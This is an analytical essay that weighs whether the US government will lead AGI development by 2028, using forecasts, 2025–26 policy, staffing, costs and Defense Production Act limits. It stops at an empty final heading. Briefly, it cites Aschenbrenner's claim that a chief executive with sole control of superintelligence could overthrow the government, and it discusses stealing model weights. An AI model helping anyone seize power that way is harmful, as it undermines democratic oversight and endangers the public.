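# Will the US government take over AGI development by 2028? The objection that it lacks the will and the capacity

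## What Aschenbrenner predicted and what would count as it coming true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The companies closest to building it, called frontier labs, are private. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One much-discussed prediction is that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have taken over from them and will be running a national project to build AGI, somewhat as it ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Critics object that the government lacks both the political will and the state capacity. They argue that nobody in power is ready to choose such a project and accept its drawbacks, and that the government doesn't have the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out. Defenders of the prediction reply that a crisis, or a visible leap in what AI can do, will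 create both the will and the capacity.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the prediction, worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He released his essay *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). It runs to 50,000 words on 165 pages (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The opening chapter makes the technical case for AGI by 2027, which Aschenbrenner called "strikingly plausible" when he announced the essay. He makes the prediction about the government in the fourth chapter, *IV. The Project*. "The Project" is his name for the effort he expects.

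### The argument and its timetable

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. If he is right, AGI is more like nuclear weapons than like the internet.

He then argues that a startup cannot be trusted with superintelligence, mainly because of security. He expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing model weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to a copy of the system) its top priority, and he thinks a private company probably could not prevent the theft. Preventing it would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material and physical protection of the data centres. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary,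 but he also argues that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government. In his view, competing labs have commercial reasons to skimp on safety, and regulation is too slow for a year when someone must decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China catches up. He adds that only a state can assemble an alliance of democracies or enforce a ban on the spread of the technology.

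Officials will come to see all this, he continues, and so the state will take charge.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", a prediction of what will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But most of the chapter gives reasons why the government *ought* to step in, and these support the forecast only if officials act on them. The whole forecast therefore depends on the step from "this is needed" to "officials will do it", for which he gives comparatively little argument. He points to how abruptly Washington moved on Covid and on the bomb, and says he is sure that people there will see the matter as he does once the stakes are clear. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes this step. It finds the premises believable (a vast scale-up in spending, AGI as the result, and AGI as essential to military competition) but denies that a takeover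 by the national security state follows from them.

Aschenbrenner concedes much to his critics on capacity. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" and says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. To refute his prediction, they therefore have to show that Washington will not or cannot start The Project, not just that it would run it badly.

*Situational Awareness* predicts that the next shocks will come in 2025 or 2026, when AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving. The mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. This might be helped along by the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs, or by frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or breaks into critical systems unaided. The Project will be under way by "late 26/27/28". An intelligence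 explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and improve very fast, will follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

As of December 2026, the prediction is not yet due. The earliest date Aschenbrenner allowed has only just arrived, and the latest is two years away. The chapter also makes a second claim, which has no deadline. He writes that the question is "not if but when", and allows that the government may notice nothing until the intelligence explosion has begun. If 2028 ends without a project, the prediction will have failed, but he could fall back on the claim without a deadline.

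### A merged national lab, or something like Boeing

What exactly would have to exist by the end of 2028? The chapter supports two quite different answers.

On a strict reading, Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading labs would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. A play-money prediction market, Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, turned part of this into a checklist: at least 200 researchers at a secure site, a project primarily in the domain of national security, and $1 trillion spent on computing power, all before 2029. Traders put the probability at 40% in December 2024 and 35% a month later. Those numbers are high for such a demanding list, and they deserve little weight because nobody stood to lose real money. One trader complained that the trillion-dollar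 condition alone would be very hard to meet. Another worried that because such projects tend to be secret, any "no" verdict could be disputed.

Other readers interpret Aschenbrenner's proposal as state ownership. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard, calls it the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history.

Aschenbrenner says a government takeover need not be literal nationalization (the government taking ownership of a company or its assets), and that he expects "a more suave orchestration". The labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Or the labs might agree, more or less voluntarily, to a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. In a footnote he notes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, and that by this standard his version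 of the project is "unprecedentedly privatized".

The objection is much stronger against the strict version of the prediction than against the loose one. The strict version requires an act of Congress on an enormous scale, cooperation between bitter commercial rivals, and a few hundred very well-paid people willing to relocate. It could fail if the will or capacity for any of these were missing. The loose version requires only a defence contract, which demands far less of everyone and is something the Pentagon signs all the time. But if any large contract between a lab and the military counted, the prediction could hardly fail, and we would learn very little from its coming true.

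The comparison with Boeing is also more precise than it first sounds. When Boeing builds a stealth fighter, it may sell it only to the government. A lab in that position would build its most capable model to a government order and hand it over, which is very different from selling the Pentagon a subscription.

### A test with two conditions

A usable definition has to draw a line somewhere between those versions. The clearest attempt comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). They count an AI system as the product of a government-led project if the US government does both of the following:

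- it decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model;
- it acquires the finished model, and so decides how, or whether, to use it.

For starting and stopping development, formal authority is enough. Officials don't have to choose the training data, and a private company can do all the work. The company can also keep a copy of the model, as long as the government can use its own copy as it sees fit.

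For the prediction to come true, the government must both control development and acquire the model. Suppose the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run and can halt the run if the president is worried about safety or security. The president never steps in, and the company trains and releases its model. This would not count, because the government never acquires the model. Now suppose the government has no part in the training, but a law requires any company whose model has certain militarily important abilities to hand over a copy. This would not count either, because the government does not control development. If both arrangements were in place, the prediction could count as having come true.

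So a president could hold a great deal of power over the labs without any government-led project existing. Two fairly undramatic rules might also together satisfy the test without moving a single researcher out of San Francisco, which is not what most people picture when they hear "Manhattan Project". *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* instead defines control as the ability to take at least 50% of the important decisions on development and deployment. This definition captures degrees of control better, but someone would have to list the decisions and count them. The IAPS conditions are easier to check, and a contract of the Boeing kind can meet them if the government holds the power to start and stop the work. They are a fair middle standard for Aschenbrenner's prediction, stricter than "heavily involved" but much easier to meet than a trillion-dollar laboratory in the desert.

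### What the IAPS workshop found

Anderson-Samways and Delaney built the test to forecast with it. They invited 26 people to a three-hour online workshop, and 11 came: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory. Each gave an estimate alone, saw the others' estimates and reasons, looked at historical data, joined a discussion and gave a final figure.

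Participants were asked to imagine that AIR-10, the report's name for an AI that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, is first developed in the US by the end of 2035, and to say how likely it is that a government-led project builds and acquires it. This standard is close to Aschenbrenner's test for AGI, which is whether a system packs a decade of human progress on algorithms into less than a year. In principle, one could check for AIR-10 by having some teams work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with the candidate system, then asking judges who do not know which is which to compare the results.

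The average answer was 34%. The forecasters were lower, at 28%, and the policy experts higher, at 40%. Participants also gave 90% intervals for their own estimates, and these averaged 11% to 61%. The 34% breaks down by the form the project might take:

| Form of project | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
| Single contractor | One private lab agrees to a contract and does the work | 9% |
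| Government lab | The work takes place in a government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | A private lab starts the work and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private lab to do the work | 3% |

The consortium and the single contractor, which rely on private companies and use the least coercion, together get about two thirds of the probability. The category that most resembles the popular image of a takeover gets 4%, but its definition is narrow, and the government seizing a company after the model was finished would not count. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system once it existed than to build it. Four expected it to prefer a supporting role, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan.

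The historical record suggests a higher probability. The researchers collected 35 past American innovations and asked how many would have passed their test. Among notable past AI developments, 23% did, compared with 40% of general-purpose technologies such as the computer, 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, and 78% of megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP. A statistical tool that places AIR-10 in all five categories and weights them equally gives 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing these data, but the group's final estimate was still far below 59%. That seems reasonable, because past AI developments are the category most similar to AGI and have the lowest share, and one participant remarked that government-led technology projects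 have become rarer since the Cold War.

The 34% is the chance workshop participants gave to a government project reaching AIR-10 first, assuming that someone in the US builds it by the end of 2035. That differs from the chance that The Project exists by 2028, because it leaves out the possibility that nobody in the US builds AIR-10 in time and allows seven more years than Aschenbrenner did. It also depends on who finishes first. If the government launched a national project in 2028 and a private lab reached AIR-10 a month ahead of it, Aschenbrenner would have been right, but the answer to the workshop's question would still be "no". The workshop did not estimate the chance that a project would simply be launched by a given date.

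### Other forecasts

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people post and update probability forecasts, have been more doubtful. When Anderson-Samways and Delaney wrote, they gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative" AI. A mid-2025 copy of that question, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), shows 15% for a government project and 76% for a for-profit company. On a related question about the first AGI, the forecast for a government project was 11% in both mid-2025 and the second half of 2026. Both questions count any government, including China's, so the chance of a US project should be lower.

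Questions with a deadline come closer to what Aschenbrenner said. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) runs to the end of 2028 and also counts control of a single project. Its forecast was 20% in autumn 2025 and 23% in June 2026. Forecasters also thought it unlikely that the government would gain a formal power to block the release of frontier models, which would not by itself meet either IAPS condition. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), which runs to the end of 2027, showed 10% in June 2025, based on only 18 forecasters.

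The forecast on one question looks much more favorable to Aschenbrenner. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, asked *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The median answer was November 2027 in October 2025, and by the second half of 2026 it had slipped to February 2028, which is still inside Aschenbrenner's window. This contradicts the other forecasts less than it appears to, because a government can launch a project and not be the first to build AGI, or launch one without taking control of any company, and the title does not specify which country has to do it.

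The forecast most like Aschenbrenner's is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. According to a co-author's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government "wakes up" in early 2027, possibly after seeing what AI could do in cyberwarfare. It draws the AI companies into a role similar to that of defence contractors, without fully nationalizing them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney say this partnership with the leading developer includes government control over key training and deployment decisions, which would nearly meet their test. *AI 2027* therefore shares Aschenbrenner's dates and supports the looser version of his claim.

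The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also thinks major government intervention is unlikely before some company has built an automated research engineer, an AI that can do the technical work of AI research. In a 2026 update, the group reported that AI coding agents had recently improved faster than it expected. The automated engineer that could trigger intervention may therefore arrive sooner, which would also leave officials less time to respond.

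## Does Washington want to run AI development?

The argument from political will has three premises: a government takes over an industry only if its leaders want to, American leaders would rather leave AI to private companies, and they can get the security they need by less drastic means than a takeover. If all three hold until the end of 2028, there will be no government-led project by then, however capable AI becomes.

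The first premise depends on what "want" means, even though it sounds like a truism. In 2008 George W. Bush's administration, which believed in free markets, took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The next year the government became the majority owner of General Motors, although Barack Obama said he had no interest in running it. Leaders sometimes take over companies they would rather leave alone, because the alternative looks worse. Officials who say they prefer private industry can therefore be expected to act on that preference only while the alternatives to a takeover look tolerable, so the objection depends heavily on the third premise.

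### What the administration did in 2025

The Trump administration's preference for leaving AI development to private companies is well documented. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which credits free markets and entrepreneurial spirit for the American lead. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "global AI dominance". Reporting is about the mildest requirement a government can place on a lab, and an administration that would not keep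 it was far from wanting to direct training runs itself.

Vice President JD Vance took the same position abroad. In February 2025, he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He promised laws that would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field, which is hard to reconcile with merging the leading companies into one national lab. He also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

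The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gives the federal government the job of creating conditions for "private-sector-led innovation". It calls for agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. It also encourages companies to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and describes the choice between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed as "fundamentally up to the developer". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted the weights of the best models guarded like the blueprints of a bomber. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and one of the plan's three signatories, had already said "We've got to let the private sector cook", as quoted in R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

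The administration also loosened controls on chip exports. Aschenbrenner had warned against letting the Gulf monarchies host the computing power for AGI, asking rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the UAE. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that officials approved exports of advanced chips to the region on 19 November 2025. Under the terms in the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if they meet security and reporting requirements. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also lists the administration's decision in May 2025 to scrap Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a set of tiered export controls, and Trump's announcement in December that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return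 for 25% of the revenue.

The export decisions are only indirect evidence about The Project, because a government can sell chips abroad and still take over labs at home. But they do show which side won when commercial and security interests conflicted. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a split inside the White House between national security experts and a business camp led by Sacks. When the administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling a weaker chip, the H20, to China, security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, calling it "a strategic misstep". They lost, but they are the people who would staff and defend a national AGI project, and the argument from political will depends on their continuing to lose.

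Trump's term runs until January 2029, so nearly all of Aschenbrenner's window falls under the administration that wrote these documents. A new president with different views would take office too late, so the prediction will fail unless this White House changes its mind within about two years.

Washington might want to run AI development, because its preference for private industry has never been absolute. The White House plan also recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to private computing power in a national emergency, high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, and joint work with the labs against hackers and insider threats. According to Phenomenal World, the Defense Department has taken a substantial stake in Mountain Pass, a rare-earth mine in California, and agreed to buy its output for ten years. So this administration is willing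 to own part of a company when it thinks national security depends on the product. The 2025 record shows that officials did not yet see AGI that way, but in 2026 the administration began to restrict the release of some frontier models.

### The official calls for a Manhattan Project

The idea of a national AGI project had some support in Washington. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to advise it, released its annual report with 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was about AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

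This recommendation is the best evidence that Aschenbrenner's thinking had spread. Five months after his essay, an official body had put his analogy at the top of its list, and the word "acquiring" even matches one of the two IAPS conditions for a government-led project. The recommendation is much weaker evidence that the government would act. The Commission can only advise, and it stressed partnerships with private companies and gave no specific investment strategy, so it may have wanted something closer to a large programme of contracts than to a government laboratory like Los Alamos. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Congress had appropriated nothing on the scale he expected.

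Matt Chessen, a former career diplomat who led AI strategy at the State Department, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also responded to the recommendation. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argued for copying the Apollo programme instead. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, which would now be around $100 billion, but Apollo was public and run by civilians. They think a secret military effort would destroy public trust in AI, concentrate power in a few hands, and start a race to build power stations and data centres, which China is very good at building. Their federal programme would pay for safety research, energy, data and approaches to AI that companies neglect, and would help schools and small businesses use the technology.

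That programme doesn't require officials to control training at the frontier labs or to acquire the result, so it would meet neither IAPS condition, even with spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The "Manhattan Project" label is therefore little evidence of a government takeover. A president who wanted to spend $100 billion a year on AGI could easily choose a version that leaves OpenAI and Anthropic in control of their own work. Chessen and Martell also admitted that any big national programme might seem unrealistic while the administration was trying to shrink the government.

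In November 2025, a year after the Commission's report, Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order, describing it in the language of the Manhattan Project. It puts the Energy Department's national laboratories, which are direct descendants of that project, to work on using AI to speed up science. The plan is to train models for scientific research on the government's own data and connect them to its supercomputers and experiments, not to build a general model to rival those of the frontier labs. An executive order also cannot appropriate money, so Genesis depends on what Congress gives the department.

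Genesis gives officials no say over when a private lab starts or stops a training run. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concludes that the rhetoric Aschenbrenner predicted has arrived but the institutions have not: there is no merger of labs, no trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies. Genesis could matter later, since it gives the government people and machines that a bigger project could use. For now, if anything, it supports the second premise, because when the White House wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, it focused the project on science and left AGI to the companies.

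### Is AI more like electricity or the bomb?

The third premise is that cheaper tools meet officials' security needs. If so, officials would stay out of the industry even if their preference for staying out weakened. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued for this premise in July 2024.

Tabarrok accepts Aschenbrenner's premises and applies the same reasoning to electricity. Electricity spread fast, gave huge advantages to those who had it, and is essential to every tank and missile factory, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. The same goes for steel, explosives and computing. The military is a customer in most of these industries, and often not the largest one.

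Tabarrok's explanation is that the government can usually leave the early steps of a weapon's production open and keep only the last few secret. A rival with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees almost every step of their production. Whether AI is another exception depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a weapon. A model that could be used as a weapon as soon as it was trained would resemble the bomb. But if an army has to combine the model with secret data, special tools and its own procedures, the model is more like electricity, and the army can guard those additions without owning the lab.

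Tabarrok takes his evidence for the second picture from Aschenbrenner's own essay. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real software problems in the SWE-Bench test, while Devin, an agent that added tools and procedures around a model, solved 14% to 23%. Much of the useful capability therefore came from those additions.

The reply is that stolen weights would be dangerous in themselves. A spy who learns everything about an American power station still has to build one, whereas a spy who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run it. China would not need the Pentagon's secret additions, because it could make its own, and a model that can automate research would help. Guarding the last steps keeps a rival from copying an American weapon, but not from building a different one on the same model. The electricity comparison fails here, and Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger, because somebody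 has to protect the weights if AGI is what he thinks it is.

That still falls short of a takeover. Privately owned firms build stealth aircraft and keep military secrets under government rules. It is also unclear how much secrecy a takeover would add. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that states could control the atomic bomb because it needed uranium-235 or plutonium, whereas AI methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with its cheaply built R1 model. Chessen and Martell likewise expect attempts to lock up AGI knowledge to fail. Officials who accept the danger of theft therefore have good reason to impose strict security on the labs, but less reason to run them.

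### Soft nationalization

Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI risk, developed this idea into a rival forecast. It argues that the government will gradually tighten its control over the labs as security worries grow, a process it calls soft nationalization, and will resort to full ownership only if nothing else works. Its reasons are partly ideological, since American policymakers think competition is why the US is ahead, and partly practical, since the frontier labs are closely tied to some of the largest companies in the world.

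The group describes thirteen sets of policy levers. Four of them, in rising order of control, compare with the IAPS test like this:

| Lever | Precedent | Would it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent government liaisons inside labs | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | No |
| Licences for developing advanced AI | Approval of new drugs | Control of development only, if officials can refuse or withdraw a licence |
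| Government representatives with votes on company boards | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Control of development only, and only with enough votes |
| A national AI agency that absorbs the labs' key teams | None given | Yes, both conditions |

In one of the group's scenarios, set in 2029, American intelligence finds signs that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones. Washington makes the labs devote substantial resources to military AI, puts its own people on their boards, and requires security clearances for key researchers and permits for the most advanced chips. Most people would say this transformed the industry, but the scenario isn't detailed enough to show whether it would count as a government-led project. That would depend, for example, on whether the board members can stop a training run and whether the military receives a lab's best model or a special-purpose one.

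Soft nationalization gives good reasons to doubt the strict version of The Project, in which labs merge and researchers move to a secure site. It is a much weaker objection to the loose version. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect literal nationalization either, and a joint venture or a Boeing-style defence contract would fit among the thirteen sets of levers. Those levers range from ordinary oversight to de facto state ownership, which makes the soft nationalization forecast very hard to get wrong. One early reader objected that many of the milder levers are just regulation, which nearly every American industry faces.

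The two forecasts differ on how far government control would go. Convergence Analysis expects officials to go only as far as their security aims require, which in nearly all cases would be short of a takeover. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would require nearly full control. Several participants in the IAPS workshop leaned towards the first view, predicting that the government would prefer a supporting role. The evidence from 2025 suggests that this view is more likely to be right about 2028, because officials started with almost no control and would have to gain most of it in three years.

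### The people who did want public ownership

By 2026 the most open demands for public ownership of AI came from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill for a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, which would give the public a large stake in the companies if they paid in shares. Owning shares is different from running a lab, but depending on the terms of the law, a stake that large could carry enough votes to decide what the lab trains.

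The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) called for the state to seize the companies and pay the owners nothing, or, in the words of the subtitle, "$20 and bus fare". Readers had mistaken an earlier column for a call to bail the companies out. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The reasons given are the loss of white-collar jobs, a financial bubble, and a few very rich men's control of a dangerous technology. Ackerman quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman suspects that such forecasts may also serve to inflate share prices.

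David Sacks worries that the labs' own warnings invite nationalization. Ackerman's essay supports his view, since it uses the companies' statements about catastrophe to argue for confiscation. A company that tells the public its product might end the human race should expect people to ask why a private company should have it.

None of this makes a takeover by 2028 much more likely. Sanders is one senator, and Ackerman is trying to make the American left comfortable with talking about taking industries from their owners, which suggests that it isn't yet. Their motives also conflict with Aschenbrenner's. He wants the state to take charge so that America reaches superintelligence before China and keeps it secret. Ackerman objects to the companies partly because they are embedding themselves in the "Security State", to which Aschenbrenner would hand the technology. A hawk and a socialist could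 both vote to take control of OpenAI and then disagree about compensation, secrecy and whether to keep building AGI at all.

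## Does the government have the people, money and legal power?

A president who wanted to take over AGI development would still need people to do the work, money to pay for it and a law that allowed it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called nationalization or a fully state-run Manhattan Project "very unlikely" because of cost, legal challenges and a "lack of state capacity, ideology and practice".

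"Practice" here means something like habit. The US government has had little interest in big nationalizations, or experience with them, for decades. Its takeovers of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and General Motors are exceptions, but those companies were failing, so they were cheap and their owners had little left to defend. The frontier labs aren't failing, so they would be expensive and their owners would have much more to defend.

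However, Belfield thinks a different arrangement is more likely, in which the US government, its allies and the leading companies form a partnership and Washington makes the main decisions. This partnership could meet both IAPS conditions, so the objection counts mostly against a government laboratory. The IAPS workshop participants seem to have agreed, since they gave a government lab 4% and nationalization another 4%. How far the objection counts against a partnership depends on how much of the work officials would have to do themselves.

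### The people work for the companies

A few large companies hold almost all the chips, talent and data needed for frontier training, as Belfield notes. The government lags even in using AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public employees said they used AI less than most Americans did. Forethought attributes the gap to too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, old computer systems, and incentives that make officials afraid to try anything new. AI use is also very uneven across the government, with the Defense Department accounting for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts.

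These figures date from early 2025 and are about using AI, which is much easier than building it. An agency that struggles to buy a chatbot won't train a frontier model, but it might still be able to supervise a company that does, just as the Pentagon buys fighter jets without knowing how to build them.

People who want the government to be ready for a national project have reached a similar view. In *America’s Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe a year of research by their company, Gladstone AI, with more than 100 interviews with people including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris think the Energy Department would probably oversee a project if one department had to. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, doubted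 that officials would run it well day to day. The field moves too fast, and it needs quick, confident bets with talent and money.

Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to high-level supervision, plus close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They give no tally of the answers, and many of their sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how large a majority "most" means.

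### What happens if the researchers leave

The government could also try to take over a lab with its staff in place. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that this could destroy what makes the lab valuable. According to jhallard, there is no fixed recipe for a state-of-the-art model, and a lot depends on a handful of researchers, their judgement under time pressure, and luck. Meta hired top people from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it still hadn't rejoined the leading American labs. Many core researchers are already rich and care a great deal about their employer's mission, and California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move to a rival whenever they like.

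jhallard then imagines how a takeover might go. The Pentagon demands a version of a lab's model that no longer refuses certain military requests, and wins in court. The lab delivers it, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people resign within a month, and the reorganizations that follow slow down other teams. Investors begin to worry about political risk, so the lab struggles to pay for computing power it has already agreed to buy. Washington guarantees those commitments and demands board seats in return. Security clearances divide the staff, customers drift away, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

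This is a thought experiment, and every step in it is a guess. It also concerns only one uncooperative lab. If the government took over all the leading American labs at once, unhappy researchers could retire or go abroad, but they couldn't join a freer American competitor.

The know-how problem may also shrink as AI improves. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025, and they expected 75% by the end of that year. AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense could do AI research itself, so a government that seized it would get much of the researchers' know-how. Tacit knowledge therefore protects the labs best in the years just before AGI, when Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in.

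Even if jhallard is right about everything, the story is about a takeover that goes badly, which Aschenbrenner's prediction allows for.

The usual reply to the staffing problem is to leave the researchers where they are and have their employers work as contractors or join a consortium. This solves most of the problem, but keeping the researchers may conflict with security, which was the main reason for The Project. Belfield says that working under government security can involve vetting of finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, needing permission to attend conferences abroad, and working in cramped, windowless rooms where nobody may bring a phone. Belfield expects requirements like these to seriously damage recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Many government sites also admit only citizens, and Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American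 labs are Chinese nationals. Strict rules could therefore drive out many of the people the contractor model is supposed to keep, but relaxing the rules to keep them would leave the secrets exposed.

Some of the security problems come from hardware and facilities rather than staffing. Harris and Harris point out that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and have privileged access to them. Many electrical transformers contain Chinese parts, and moving production of such components to the US or its allies would take years. Special forces veterans who toured a data centre found a way to knock out a $2 billion facility for at least six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. The government could still launch a project, but it could not quickly give it the protection Aschenbrenner has in mind.

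### Buying the labs or directing them

Chessen and Martell put the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project at $100 billion a year, which is no longer an unusual sum in the AI industry. According to Harris and Harris, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That's three times Chessen and Martell's figure, and almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

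Buying the labs would be an additional expense, which Belfield thinks would run to trillions of dollars at the market rate. A $2 trillion bill would equal 20 years of spending at the Manhattan Project's rate and exceed the entire annual discretionary budget. The companies would still need enormous sums for chips and electricity after the purchase. The purchase might also frighten investors, since technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value and much of that value depends on hopes for AI.

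Directing the labs could be far cheaper. Placing 1,000 engineers, inspectors and security officers in them, at $500,000 each a year, would cost the government $500 million a year, or 0.5% of a Manhattan-sized budget. Private investors would keep paying for the computers as long as they expected a profit. Harris and Harris would let them earn returns on any model the project could safely sell, and the IAPS definition allows this. The government would still have to pay for things that investors have little reason to fund, such as research on controlling AI and protection against foreign spies. Hardened data centres could push the total well above $500 million.

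So cost is a strong objection to the government buying the labs, but a weak one to directing them. Whether it could raise the money to buy them also depends partly on political will. Belfield notes that governments borrowed heavily for the world wars, and to a lesser extent for the financial crisis and Covid, but that US governments have refused to borrow trillions for clean energy. Belfield expects politicians to treat advanced AI more like climate change than like a war. Harris and Harris think Congress might approve unprecedented funds if warning shots made AI look obviously like a weapon of mass destruction, but by then it would probably be too late to start a project with reasonable security.

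### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The law that comes up most often is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Ackerman wanted to use against the labs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that it contains several powers of very different strength:

| Power | What the president can do | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
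| Information | Make labs report on training and safety tests | Biden used it for AI |
| Priority | Move government orders to the front of the queue | Agencies use it regularly |
| Compelled contracts | Make a company accept and carry out an order | Largely untested |
| Allocation | Control the distribution of materials, services and facilities | Barely used since the Korean War |

The hard question is whether the government can demand a product that a company doesn't already make. Some agencies think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court cited by the law professor Rozenshtein, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. The government could answer that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

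An order to build AGI would be subject to this dispute, since no lab already sells AGI. A president could also try to use the allocation power over chips and data centres to decide which training runs go ahead. The act's wording is broad enough to make the attempt plausible, but courts have become sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. The extension in force in February 2026 ran only through September of that year, so using the act in 2027 or 2028 depends on Congress having renewed it.

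None of these powers transfers ownership of a company. To take ownership of a lab, the government would have to pay "just compensation" under the Fifth Amendment. Courts usually take that to mean market value, which would bring the price to the trillions Belfield cites, far more than Ackerman's "$20 and bus fare". The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it.

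A voluntary contract avoids nearly all of this. Belfield expects a partnership partly because willing companies don't delay the government with lawsuits.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

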